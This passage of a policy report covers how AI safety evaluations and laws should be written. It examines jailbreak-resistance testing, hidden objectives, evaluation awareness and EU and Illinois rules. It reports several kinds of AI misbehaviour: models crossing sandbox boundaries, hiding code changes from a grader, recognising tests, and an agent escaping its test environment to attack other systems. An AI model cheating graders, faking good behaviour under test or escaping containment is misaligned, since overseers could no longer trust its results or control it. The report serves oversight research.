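Most of the work goes into supporting the claim about safeguards and procedures. Experts first write requests representative of what a novice on that route would ask. Paid testers then try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each tester gets answered and how long it takes. Graders compare each answer with what the model would have given without safeguards, so a vague or incomplete answer earns only partial credit.

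Banning testers' accounts would slow the exercise down, so the developer leaves the accounts open and tells the testers when it would have banned them. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the testers' totals. The resulting curve shows how much time an attacker has to spend evading safeguards to get a given number of answers.

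Clymer and colleagues then turn time into risk. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts per year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *p(t)* the chance of success after *t* days of work, and *f(t)* the distribution of how long people keep trying. The annual risk is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p(t)* *f(t)* d*t*

Safeguards reduce the risk by using up attackers' time. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model needs *r* answers and makes *Q* requests a day, which takes *r*/*Q* days. If evading the safeguards for those answers takes another *E(r)* days, the novice needs *r*/*Q* + *E(r)* days to reach the same chance of success, and many people will have given up by then. The risk that the assistant adds is the risk *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* with no assistant.

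In an invented example, 20 people try each year, and safeguards make every answer take four times as long. Eighteen of them give up after 40 days, having made only 10 days' worth of progress. Clymer and colleagues assume that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks, so those 18 have no chance.

| | Chance of success for the 18 who give up after 40 days | Chance of success for the two who persist for 240 days | Expected successes per year |
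|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| Unprotected assistant | 1% | 5% | 0.28 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 1.5% | 0.03 |

The unprotected assistant would add 0.27 successes per year, and the protected one would add 0.02, or about one every 50 years. The safeguard in this example could be beaten, but most people gave up before beating it.

If someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request, the evasion time falls almost to zero and the risk gradually climbs towards that of the unprotected assistant. The rise is gradual because attempts take time. In a simulation Clymer and colleagues ran with example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold. Their hypothetical developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month. After release, the developer keeps paying people to look for jailbreaks and also buys them on black markets.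 An auditor could test the speed of its response with a drill.

The calculation depends on six assumptions about how novices behave, and Clymer and colleagues admit that some are false. They think a developer can make them all conservative, so that any errors overstate the risk, but they call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Too much caution would cause false alarms that burden companies for no benefit. The method works worst for attacks that need only a few answers or a few days, because the developer would have no time to respond.

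Rising capability weakens the case in other ways. In the example, only novices gain much from the assistant, but Anthropic said in its June card that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If that is right, the $30,000 limit no longer describes the people the safeguards have to stop, and the developer would have to hire testers who can outdo a well-funded team of experts. Clymer and colleagues also assume that nobody outside the company is both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, which isn't true of an open-weight model.

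Their case also assumes that the model behaves the same way in the developer's tests as it does in use. In May 2025 they defended this assumption partly by arguing that models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. So even the safeguard argument includes a small inability argument, which, like the others, will stop holding as models grow more capable.

### Showing that a model wouldn't choose to

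Developers mostly test a model's disposition by giving it chances to misbehave. To test Opus 5.5, Anthropic had another Claude model invent situations in which Opus 5.5 might break out of its restricted computer environment. Opus 5.5 attempted to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases. Anthropic rated all of these attempts low severity because the model only read material it shouldn't have reached, stopped at stronger barriers and reported what it had done.

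But events outside such tests can undermine their results. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models will act in unintended ways from "very low" to "low". In its September system card, it attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour during cybersecurity evaluations.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no amount of behavioural testing can prove the absence of a hidden objective. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

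Suppose an examiner initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one always passes the tests. If a model with a hidden objective would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the examiner's estimate to about 0.1%. If such a model would always pass, the estimate stays at 1% however many tests the model passes. Behavioural tests are therefore useful only if a model with a hidden objective would sometimes fail them, and models may get better at hiding objectives as their other abilities improve.

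Seth and Sankarapu sort claims by the evidence they need:

| Claim | Are behavioural tests enough? | Does it need evidence from inside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or a specified degree of robustness | Yes | No |
| The model has a certain ability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model doesn't deceive | No | Yes |

The table has no row for the claim that a model lacks an ability, although developers make this claim first. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as evidence of narrow limits on ability but not of limits on catastrophic ability, which seems about right. A model that fails a test may be unable to do the task, may have been tested poorly, or may be holding back, and the last possibility matters more as models improve.

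#### The audit gap

They use the term "audit gap" for the distance between the access a law's evidence seems to assume and the access that independent examiners can actually get. They measure it on a five-step scale:

1. testing a model's behaviour;
2. reading documents about it;
3. partial access to its internals;
4. full access to its internals;
5. examiners embedded on behalf of a state.

Examiners such as METR and AISI mostly test behaviour. If a law relies on them to confirm something that only the model's internals could reveal, behavioural tests are not enough. Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 laws, frameworks and other instruments, paying particular attention to seven. They rate California's SB 53 among the worst and Singapore's AI Verify scheme as the best, because ordinary tests can settle many of AI Verify's claims.

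The distinction is useful, but the ratings are less solid. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text, and they acknowledge that the ratings are partly a judgement about what examiners ought to be able to obtain. They also rate SB 53 inconsistently. In their table, its evidence assumes only behavioural tests and documents, but in their diagram, its claims about catastrophic ability are at the level of access to internals. The passage on thresholds that METR quotes from SB 53 requires a company to describe how it assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, not to prove that the model has no hidden objectives. Some of the audit gap may therefore come from reading more into a law than it requires.

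Requiring evidence from inside models would also create business for anyone who sells the tools to produce it. Both authors work at Lexsi Labs, which would stand to gain if it sells interpretability tools. That would be a reason to look harder at their proposed remedy, but the argument about identical records doesn't depend on who makes it.

#### Evidence from inside the model

One objection is that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, isn't ready for this job. Researchers still can't fully work out how large models store information, because a single artificial neuron can help represent many unrelated things. One prominent method for separating these representations has often done worse than much simpler techniques. Seth and Sankarapu accept this objection, so they propose a voluntary pilot rather than a legal requirement.

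In the pilot, a developer would support a claim with refusal rates and three other kinds of evidence. The first is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity, for instance to predict whether the model should refuse a request. The second is activation patching, in which researchers alter parts of that activity to find out which ones cause a behaviour. The third is a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside examiner would repeat all three on secure hardware, with a fixed computing budget and pass marks set beforehand, and would publish the result even if the attempt failed.

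Seth and Sankarapu cite encouraging early results in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But if 100 of 100,000 answers were deceptive, such a probe would flag at least 95 of them and about 1,000 honest answers, so roughly nine in ten flags would be false alarms. The bigger uncertainty is whether a probe that works on deception researchers have set up would also detect a kind they hadn't thought of.

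The size of current models is another obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think it is feasible now to run the probes and smaller patching experiments on models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but not yet the full set on the largest models. Outsiders can already examine the internals of open-weight models, but the comparison would still require the developer to release a copy of the model from before safety training.

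The pilot also wouldn't prove that a model has no hidden objective, which the paper says behavioural tests can't do. Its example claim is that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. Examiners can check that claim against a set of requests, but a model could satisfy it and still have a hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu say that if the pilot fails, lawmakers should narrow the claims they ask developers to prove, but narrowing them might be wise even if the pilot succeeds.

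### Models that notice the test

All of these arguments get weaker if the model can tell when someone is testing it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research, reported that a model's rate of such evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during a single OpenAI training run. In its June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic also reports significant evaluation awareness, which the model didn't always put into words.

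Counting only what a model writes down would therefore understate its awareness. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s System Card*, an outside critique of an earlier card, argues that Anthropic underestimated awareness and that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses whatever it never writes down. It adds that models from the same family did much of the evaluating and may share the same blind spots. The critique concludes that Anthropic sounded more confident than its methods justified, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

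A model that knows it is being tested isn't necessarily hiding anything, but a developer that relies on its good behaviour in tests has to show that this awareness didn't produce the behaviour. The developer could report results separately for runs in which the model showed no sign of noticing the test, and compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of real use.

Models that cheat cause a different problem, because their results depend on how testers score the cheating. In June 2026, METR tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It published three estimates, which varied with how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated, and it didn't consider them robust. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 honestly, passes 15 by cheating and fails the other 25. Its score is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if it counts as success, and about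 71% if the testers discard those 15 runs.

The best figure depends on the claim. The 60% is the most useful to a company choosing a coding tool, because cheating doesn't repair software. For an inability argument about hacking, a regulator should probably look at the 75%, since a model that tricks the marking software has shown some of that skill. For a disposition argument, the 15 cheated runs are the main finding, whatever the score. Anthropic has seen Claude hide code changes from an automated grader during training. When Anthropic later asked Sonnet 5.5 to summarise the records of such sessions, the model mentioned the hidden changes 96.2% of the time. That is reassuring about honesty afterwards, but less so about the original behaviour.

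### One duty for all three arguments

A single duty can cover every stage if it lets developers change their safety argument as models grow more capable. For each serious threat, a developer would state whether it relies on the model's inability, on safeguards or on the model's disposition, and would supply evidence for that argument. It would also state in advance which result would show that the argument no longer holds, as Anthropic did with its 85% threshold. The law wouldn't need separate rules for each level of capability, or have to use training compute as a proxy for capability. A university group with a protein model could usually rely on inability alone, and wouldn't have to address hidden objectives in a system that only proposes sequences.

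The duty would have to apply before an argument fails, because developers need time to gather the evidence for safeguards. Hiring testers and measuring how long bans delay people could easily take months. Some rules already push developers to look ahead. According to METR, the code of practice for the EU's AI Act asks companies to define at least one measurable level of risk that their model has not yet reached. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, not just at release, for models that reach its highest capability level.

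Requiring stronger evidence for stronger claims doesn't help with a model's disposition, because nobody can produce evidence strong enough to show that a highly capable model has no hidden objectives. If the law made such proof a condition of release, no developer of these models could comply, whether it hosted the model or published the weights. A company could comply with a law that only required it to file its evidence, but it could do so by truthfully reporting that it had tested for hidden objectives, found none and couldn't rule them out.

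In some settings, a developer can avoid the problem by making a narrower claim. The company behind the purchasing agent can test whether the ordering system blocks unapproved orders, much as the power-grid operator tests its blocking device. It then doesn't have to prove that its model would never try to order controlled materials. This works because the agent can act only through one system, which the company controls. A general-purpose agent with access to a browser, a bank account and other people's computers can act through many systems that its developer doesn't control, so for now the developer would have to rely partly on behavioural tests that the model may recognise as tests.

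## How to write a legal duty that outlasts particular tests

If models can learn to recognise tests, researchers will have to keep replacing the tests, and a statute that names particular tests will soon be out of date. Lawmakers have had similar trouble with nuclear reactors, hard hats and encryption. They have five common ways to write a duty that doesn't depend on one test, and each can fail in a different way.

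### Five drafting devices

A state-of-the-art clause requires the best method currently recognised, without naming it. Germany's nuclear law allows a licence only if precautions match the state of science and technology. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld that wording in 1978, in a case about the fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar. The judges accepted that it was open-ended, but thought it protected people better than a fixed rule would, because the required precautions would increase as knowledge grew.

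The clause works badly if experts disagree about the best method, or if the best method isn't good enough. For example, a developer could use the best available tests for hidden objectives and still prove very little. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (July 2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, deals with the second weakness in its ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. A provider's safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and also demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

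A statute can also refer to a technical standard that an outside body writes and revises. If the statute names one edition, the law becomes outdated when that edition does. Until 2009, American workplace rules on hard hats named the 1986 edition of an industry standard, although newer editions had come out in 1997 and 2003. If the statute refers to whichever edition is current, the standards body can change the law without a vote by the legislature, and companies that can afford to send engineers to its meetings have the most influence.

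EU product law gives products that follow certain standards a presumption of conformity. If a toy maker follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, the authorities assume that the toy is legal. The toy maker can also prove safety in another way. This gives companies certainty and leaves room for better methods, but the presumption can protect a company after a test has stopped working. If attackers defeat an AI standard's test in March and the Commission doesn't withdraw the standard until December, developers can rely on a useless test for nine months.

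To avoid that, the law can give accepted methods an end date. In 2019 the American standards agency NIST announced that federal agencies would have to stop encrypting data with Triple DES, an old method, after 2023. The agencies had years to switch, and a better method already existed. Without a replacement, an authority has to choose between having no accepted method and renewing one it no longer trusts.

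Scheduled review is weaker because people can keep using a method after a reviewer finds it inadequate. Reviews can also be too rare. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) schedules a general review for August 2029 and every four years after that. FrontierMath's hardest problems lasted 14 months. If a test lasted only that long after one review, it would be out of date for 34 of the 48 months before the next.

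Fifth, the law can require retesting after a change. In the United States, makers of medical devices need new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety. Since 2022 they have also been able to get a plan of future changes approved in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. This suits software that developers often retrain.

The difficulty is deciding which changes are big enough to require a new full test. Suppose a developer updates its model every week, and each update raises the model's success rate on a dangerous task by 1% of its previous value. No single update looks important, but after a year the rate is 1.01⁵² ≈ 1.68 times what it was. The law should therefore require each update to be compared with the last version that was fully tested, rather than the previous week's.

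### Article 55 and the open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act and the documents under it use all five devices. The main evaluation duty, in Article 55, applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those that match the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Providers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

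A test can't easily be both "standardised" and "state of the art". Standards bodies usually need years to agree on a protocol, but researchers can find a better way to attack a model in a month. A developer may therefore have to choose between a widely recognised test and an effective one.

The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that the Commission can amend the criteria for systemic risk, including the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, through delegated acts, which are rules the statute empowers it to adopt. A provider can also argue that its own model doesn't present systemic risks. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the people who drafted the safety rules under Article 55 said they had assumed the rules would cover only 5 to 15 providers, and warned that the compute threshold might soon stop being appropriate.

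The Act exempts open-source developers from some of its other duties. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) shows that they don't have to write the technical documentation required of other general-purpose providers, or the information pack for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. To qualify, they must publish the weights under a licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model.

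The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* makes clear that the exemption from documentation ends once a model has systemic risk, and Article 55 has no open-source exception. The developer of a leading open-weight model therefore has the same evaluation duty as OpenAI. This seems better than the White House's reported exemption for all open-weight models, since an open model loses its lighter treatment as it becomes more capable. But an open-weight model that falls just short of the systemic-risk classification could still be dangerous in one area, and Article 55 would not require its developer to evaluate it.

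### What the Code of Practice asks for

Article 55 doesn't explain how to carry out an evaluation. Most of the detail is in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted in under ten months. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission presents the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance, but only a harmonised standard can create a presumption of conformity.

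Companies that don't sign the Code, such as Meta, have to show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission suggests that these companies compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that they may get more requests for information, because the regulator will understand less about what they are doing. This is reasonable, but it makes the Code the benchmark even for companies that rejected it.

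The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations but doesn't prescribe a particular test. It defines best practice as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available, and the state of the art as the forefront of research beyond that. Companies therefore can't lower the requirement by all agreeing to do less, although somebody still has to decide where the forefront is.

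Before release, a developer writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- all relevant evaluation results, with an explanation of the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation;
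- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk from the fully elicited model;
- the safeguards' limitations;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

This is close to a safety case, and it would expose the two-day test with no tools. Five samples won't reveal much, though. If 2% of a model's answers contain a problem that the developer's scoring missed, the chance that five random answers include one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The AI Office would need about 150 answers for a 95% chance of seeing one. It can ask for more samples and probably should do so routinely.

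The Code also requires developers to keep their evidence current. A developer must update its report if a condition stated in the report occurs, if the model gains abilities or tools, if people start using it very differently, or if better evaluation methods cast doubt on the old results. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the changed version. Its most capable models generally need an updated report every six months, unless their abilities and behaviour haven't changed. Developers must also reassess their general safety framework at least once a year.

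#### Relying on a similar model

A developer doesn't have to repeat everything for a model that resembles one already shown to be safe. The older model, called a safe reference model, must have completed the full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. It can then treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk on three conditions:

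1. It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies needs fewer outside evaluations. If it qualifies for every identified risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update. This saves a lot of work on small variants of a tested model. A developer could use another company's open-weight model as the reference, but only if the developer had all the information needed for a full assessment, which includes much more than the weights.

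The rule could allow the same drift as a marginal-risk test. If a developer completes model B's assessment with less outside testing because B is similar enough to model A, the text appears to let B serve as the reference for model C. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring developers to compare each new model with the last one in the chain that outsiders fully tested.

#### Open weights under the Code

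The Code covers open-weight models under its general safeguard requirements rather than in a separate chapter. Safeguards must be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". An open-weight developer would therefore have to test fine-tuned copies of its model, while a company that hosts its model and doesn't offer fine-tuning could concentrate on jailbreaks. The Code lists initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard.

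Some measures depend on control that an open-weight developer no longer has. One is the duty to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its risk becomes unacceptable. The developer can still check public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse, which the Code accepts as a form of monitoring.

The security rules treat publication more sensibly. A developer has to protect the weights against theft until it publishes them. It also doesn't have to protect a model that is less capable than some model anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain nothing. That reasoning fails if the weaker model is unusually good at one dangerous task, so the comparison should cover each serious risk separately.

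### The cost of waiting for standards

The AI Act also regulates high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and it relies on harmonised standards to explain how to comply. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies didn't finish in time. The EU then postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

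The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Under its version, the duties would have started once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. The legislators chose fixed dates, which at least prevent an unfinished standard from automatically postponing the law again. In their final text, the European Parliament and Council justified the delay mainly on the grounds that standards and guidance were late, as were the national authorities that had to supervise compliance. They concluded that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much.

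Companies could in principle have complied without the standards, because the Act lets them prove compliance in other ways, but the legislators decided that this option wasn't enough. A developer that designs its own proof pays for the design and still doesn't know whether a regulator will accept it. A law that relies on outside standards therefore needs a temporary substitute ready on the day its duties begin. The general-purpose rules had the Code of Practice as a substitute, and the EU didn't postpone them.

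### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of requests concerned security, independent evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published adequate summaries of their training data.

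The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, and that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies. Timing may be one difficulty, because OpenAI's agent escaped from a testing environment and several of the Act's duties concern models that a company has placed on the market.

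If a provider's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have announced such an evaluation or a fine. The requests show that a regulator can start enforcing an open-ended duty without a list of approved tests. It is still unknown whether a regulator could prove that a company's evaluation fell short of the state of the art.

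### An illustrative clause

A legislature could combine the most useful parts of these devices in a fairly short clause. The wording below is an illustration written for this report and doesn't come from any statute or bill.

> **Safeguard claims**
>
> (1) Before releasing a covered AI system, a developer shall file a claim for each threat listed in the Schedule, with supporting evidence.
>
> (2) The developer shall state:
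>
> (a) *the claim*: what the system cannot do, or what a safeguard prevents, and how reliably;
>
> (b) *the threat*: who might cause the harm, and with what skill, money and time;
>
> (c) *the setting*: how people will get the system, what tools it can use and how others can change it;
>
> (d) *the method*: how the developer tested the claim, why that method suits the claim, and every relevant result;
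>
> (e) *known weaknesses*: attacks that succeeded, untested conditions and the largest effect the evidence cannot rule out;
>
> (f) *expiry*: the date and the events that will end the claim.
>
> (3) The developer shall use a method that the authority currently recognises, or show that another method gives equal or better evidence.
>
> (4) When a claim expires, the developer shall promptly renew it, replace it with a claim the developer can prove, or restrict the system as far as the developer still can.

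The Schedule stops a developer from choosing only easy threats, and the list of weaknesses makes it harder to hide a bad test. The clause sets no pass mark, so it only requires developers to file evidence. To block unsafe releases, legislators would have to add a limit on acceptable risk and say who applies it.

Here is how three developers might use it.

| System | Claim | What would end the claim | Supplementary rule |
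|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier model | Novices with free accounts can't get enough help to make a known weapon | A jailbreak stays open for two weeks, the model gains new tools, or six months pass | Duties during internal testing, and evidence that the weights are secure |
| Open-weight release | An attacker with $250,000 can't retrain a copy to give that help | Someone does it for less, or the release is two years old | A safety margin at release that allows for cheaper attacks |
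| Biological design model | The model adds little to the tools trained biologists already have | Someone restores the data its developer left out, or a new laboratory method makes its designs more useful | A definition that covers narrow models, and affordable specialist testing |

#### The hosted model

The clause works best for the hosted model because its developer can still act after a claim expires. If a claim expires because a jailbreak has stayed open for two weeks, for example, the developer can close the jailbreak, test again and renew the claim, or restrict access in the meantime.

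However, the clause applies only when a company is about to release a model, which is too late for some risks. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face was still being tested. An additional rule should require a narrower claim before a company gives a highly capable model tools or network access internally. That claim would mostly concern containment, such as whether the agent can reach the internet from its testing environment. The company could test the barriers with a program that deliberately tries to escape.

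#### The open-weight release

The method requirement works for open weights without special wording. Since the setting includes changes that other people can make, a test of the unmodified model would not support the claim. The EU's ban on non-consensual sexual images is less demanding, because it covers harmful outputs that a user can get "without requiring significant technical modification". That wording may suit an image app, but in a rule about weapons, people could dispute whether it covers a model whose refusals someone could remove in ten minutes.

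Expiry is the weak part. Suppose it costs $4 million today to turn a published model into one that could help with a weapon, and the cost halves every six months. It reaches $250,000 after four halvings, or two years. The claim then expires, but the copies remain. For the claim to last three years, the developer would have to show a cost of $16 million at release. (These figures are invented, and real costs could fall suddenly when somebody publishes a better method.)

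A supplementary rule should therefore require open-weight developers to justify how long their claim will hold and explain what happens after that. They could show that defenders will have repaired the relevant systems by then, or that other models will have made the release irrelevant. If the claim fails early, the developer should at least have to warn the authority and the platforms that distribute the model. This rule would apply to anyone who gives up control of a system, so it needn't mention open weights.

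#### The biological design model

For the biological model, the clause accepts a comparison with existing design tools in place of a refusal test.

However, the clause would not cover biological models if "covered AI system" meant a general-purpose model above a compute threshold. The law would need a second definition for them, as President Biden's 2023 order had, but that definition could depend on a listed dangerous function instead of training compute.

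A university group also needs a cheaper way to comply. The EU's Code lets small companies give less detail, but a less detailed report on a dangerous model is of little use to a reviewer. A better option is for a public laboratory to run the expensive comparisons and share the results with developers. Some findings should stay confidential, because a list of the model's most dangerous successes could help someone misuse it.

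### Fair notice

Companies can object that words such as "state of the art" and "suits the claim" don't tell them what the law requires until an official decides that they have broken it. The hotel company Wyndham raised a similar objection after hackers broke into its computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC sued it under a law that forbids "unfair" practices but doesn't mention passwords or firewalls, and Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of the security standard it had to meet. In 2015 a US federal appeals court rejected that argument, partly because the FTC had published guidance and earlier complaints about similar failures.

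The FTC did worse in 2018, when another appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required a reasonable security programme without specifying what the company had to do. This probably means that an AI statute can be broad but a regulator's orders under it have to be specific. The regulator could order a developer to repeat the jailbreak test with retrained copies by a certain date, rather than to "improve its testing".

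The regulator can answer much of the objection by publishing guidance with examples of claims it accepted and rejected, with dangerous details removed. Companies also need free access to any standards the guidance relies on. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public had a right to see four harmonised standards, mostly for toys, that a standards body had been selling.

A safe harbour gives companies more certainty by protecting those that follow a recognised method. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that follows a listed cybersecurity framework has a defence if someone sues it over a data breach. When the framework changes, the company has a year to adopt the new version or lose the defence. An AI law could use the same design with a shorter deadline. It should protect a developer from a fine for choosing a recognised method, but not excuse it from fixing a weakness it later discovers.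 Otherwise, companies would have an incentive to keep using old tests.

Penalties can also reflect how clear the duty was. Fines under SB 53 depend on the severity of the violation, and the AI Act requires the Commission to consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted. An order to retest would usually be enough for a developer that made a reasonable choice of method but turned out to be wrong. A developer that ignored published guidance could pay a moderate fine. The largest fines would be for hiding results or knowingly making a false claim, because companies don't need guidance to know that these are wrong. The penalty for failing to test should also be higher than for promptly reporting a bad result, or developers will again have a reason not to test.

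## Who decides that the evidence is enough

If the law leaves methods open, somebody has to decide whether a developer's method was good enough. Suppose a developer claims that novices can't get help from its model with a known weapon, and reports that 40 testers found no way to get such help in two weeks. The testers may have done all anyone could, or they may have needed another month to learn the model's weak points. The developer, a private auditor, a government body or a court could decide which is more likely.

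| Judge | Expertise | Access | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Usually the most, at least about its own model | Everything | None | Can fix a safeguard or cancel a release |
| Private auditor | Varies, and few can assess both a model and a company | Whatever the law or the contract provides | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Can criticise the developer in a report |
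| Government body | Strong on secret matters such as weapons, often thin elsewhere | Whatever the law compels or the developer volunteers | Free of the company, less free of politicians | Can block a release, if a statute allows it |
| Court | Relies on each side's experts | Can compel documents and testimony, but only in a lawsuit | High | Can impose fines and orders, usually after the event |

American law has mostly left the decision to the developer. OpenAI's own safety group decided that gpt-oss was safe enough to publish, and Anthropic wrote, applied and then reworded its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. These judgements may well have been right, but outsiders had little evidence beyond the companies' own accounts.

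### Illinois's annual audit

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) resembles California's SB 53 in most respects, including its thresholds for training compute and revenue. Latham & Watkins (2026) identified no equivalent to its audit requirement in California or New York law. An early version of New York's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, contained an audit clause, but legislators removed it.

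A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main section, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. That section covers the developer's safety framework, its reports on new models and its public statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the audits, so an auditor hired early in 2028 may have little conduct to examine.

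The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer picks the auditor, and the Act doesn't require any official to approve the choice. California's SB 813 has the state designate auditors. Another California bill, AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public registry where AI auditors would enrol and people could report misconduct. A registry would help developers avoid auditors with bad records, but enrolling doesn't show that an auditor is competent.

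Illinois gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking copies or notes. The Act doesn't expressly mention running tests on the model. An auditor could argue that testing is necessary, and a developer could answer that the job is to check documents.

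The audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the audit's methods, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

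The Act gives these officials access to the report "with redactions" if they ask for it. But it also exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one. A regulator who sees only what the developer leaves unredacted is in a weak position to judge the auditor's work. The developer must still keep the full version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

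A first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million each. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum first fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue, which might be less than the price of a thorough audit. Only the Attorney General can sue. Developers can be fined for skipping the audit or breaking their own frameworks, but not simply for receiving a critical audit report.

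### What the auditor measures against

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't define the phrase. In American accounting, generally accepted auditing standards are the rules for examining a company's accounts. They cover matters such as the auditor's training and independence, how to plan the work and how much evidence to collect. An AI auditor could borrow much of this, but the standards don't include guidance on judging the quality of a jailbreak test.

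No settled AI standard fills the gap. Sayash Kapoor, whose argument for regulating uses appeared earlier, told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, November 2026) that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. Testers used to check whether the agent had booked the right flight, but that check can miss a serious mistake along the way.

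Accountants also examine claims that aren't about money, such as a company's reported carbon emissions. Their rules for this work require suitable criteria, meaning criteria that competent examiners would apply in much the same way. Under SB 315, the closest thing to such criteria is the developer's own framework. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to two weeks of attacks by outside testers before each release, and the records show nine days. The auditor has found a deviation, but doesn't have to say whether two weeks is long enough for the testers to find anything.

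So the audit mainly tests compliance. Latham & Watkins call it a "compliance audit", and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering the developer's obligations and its internal controls for meeting them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as a move from transparency to independent verification. The auditor is independent, but mostly verifies whether the company did what it promised. ARI's plan included a separate judgement about whether the promises were adequate, which Illinois does not assign to anyone.

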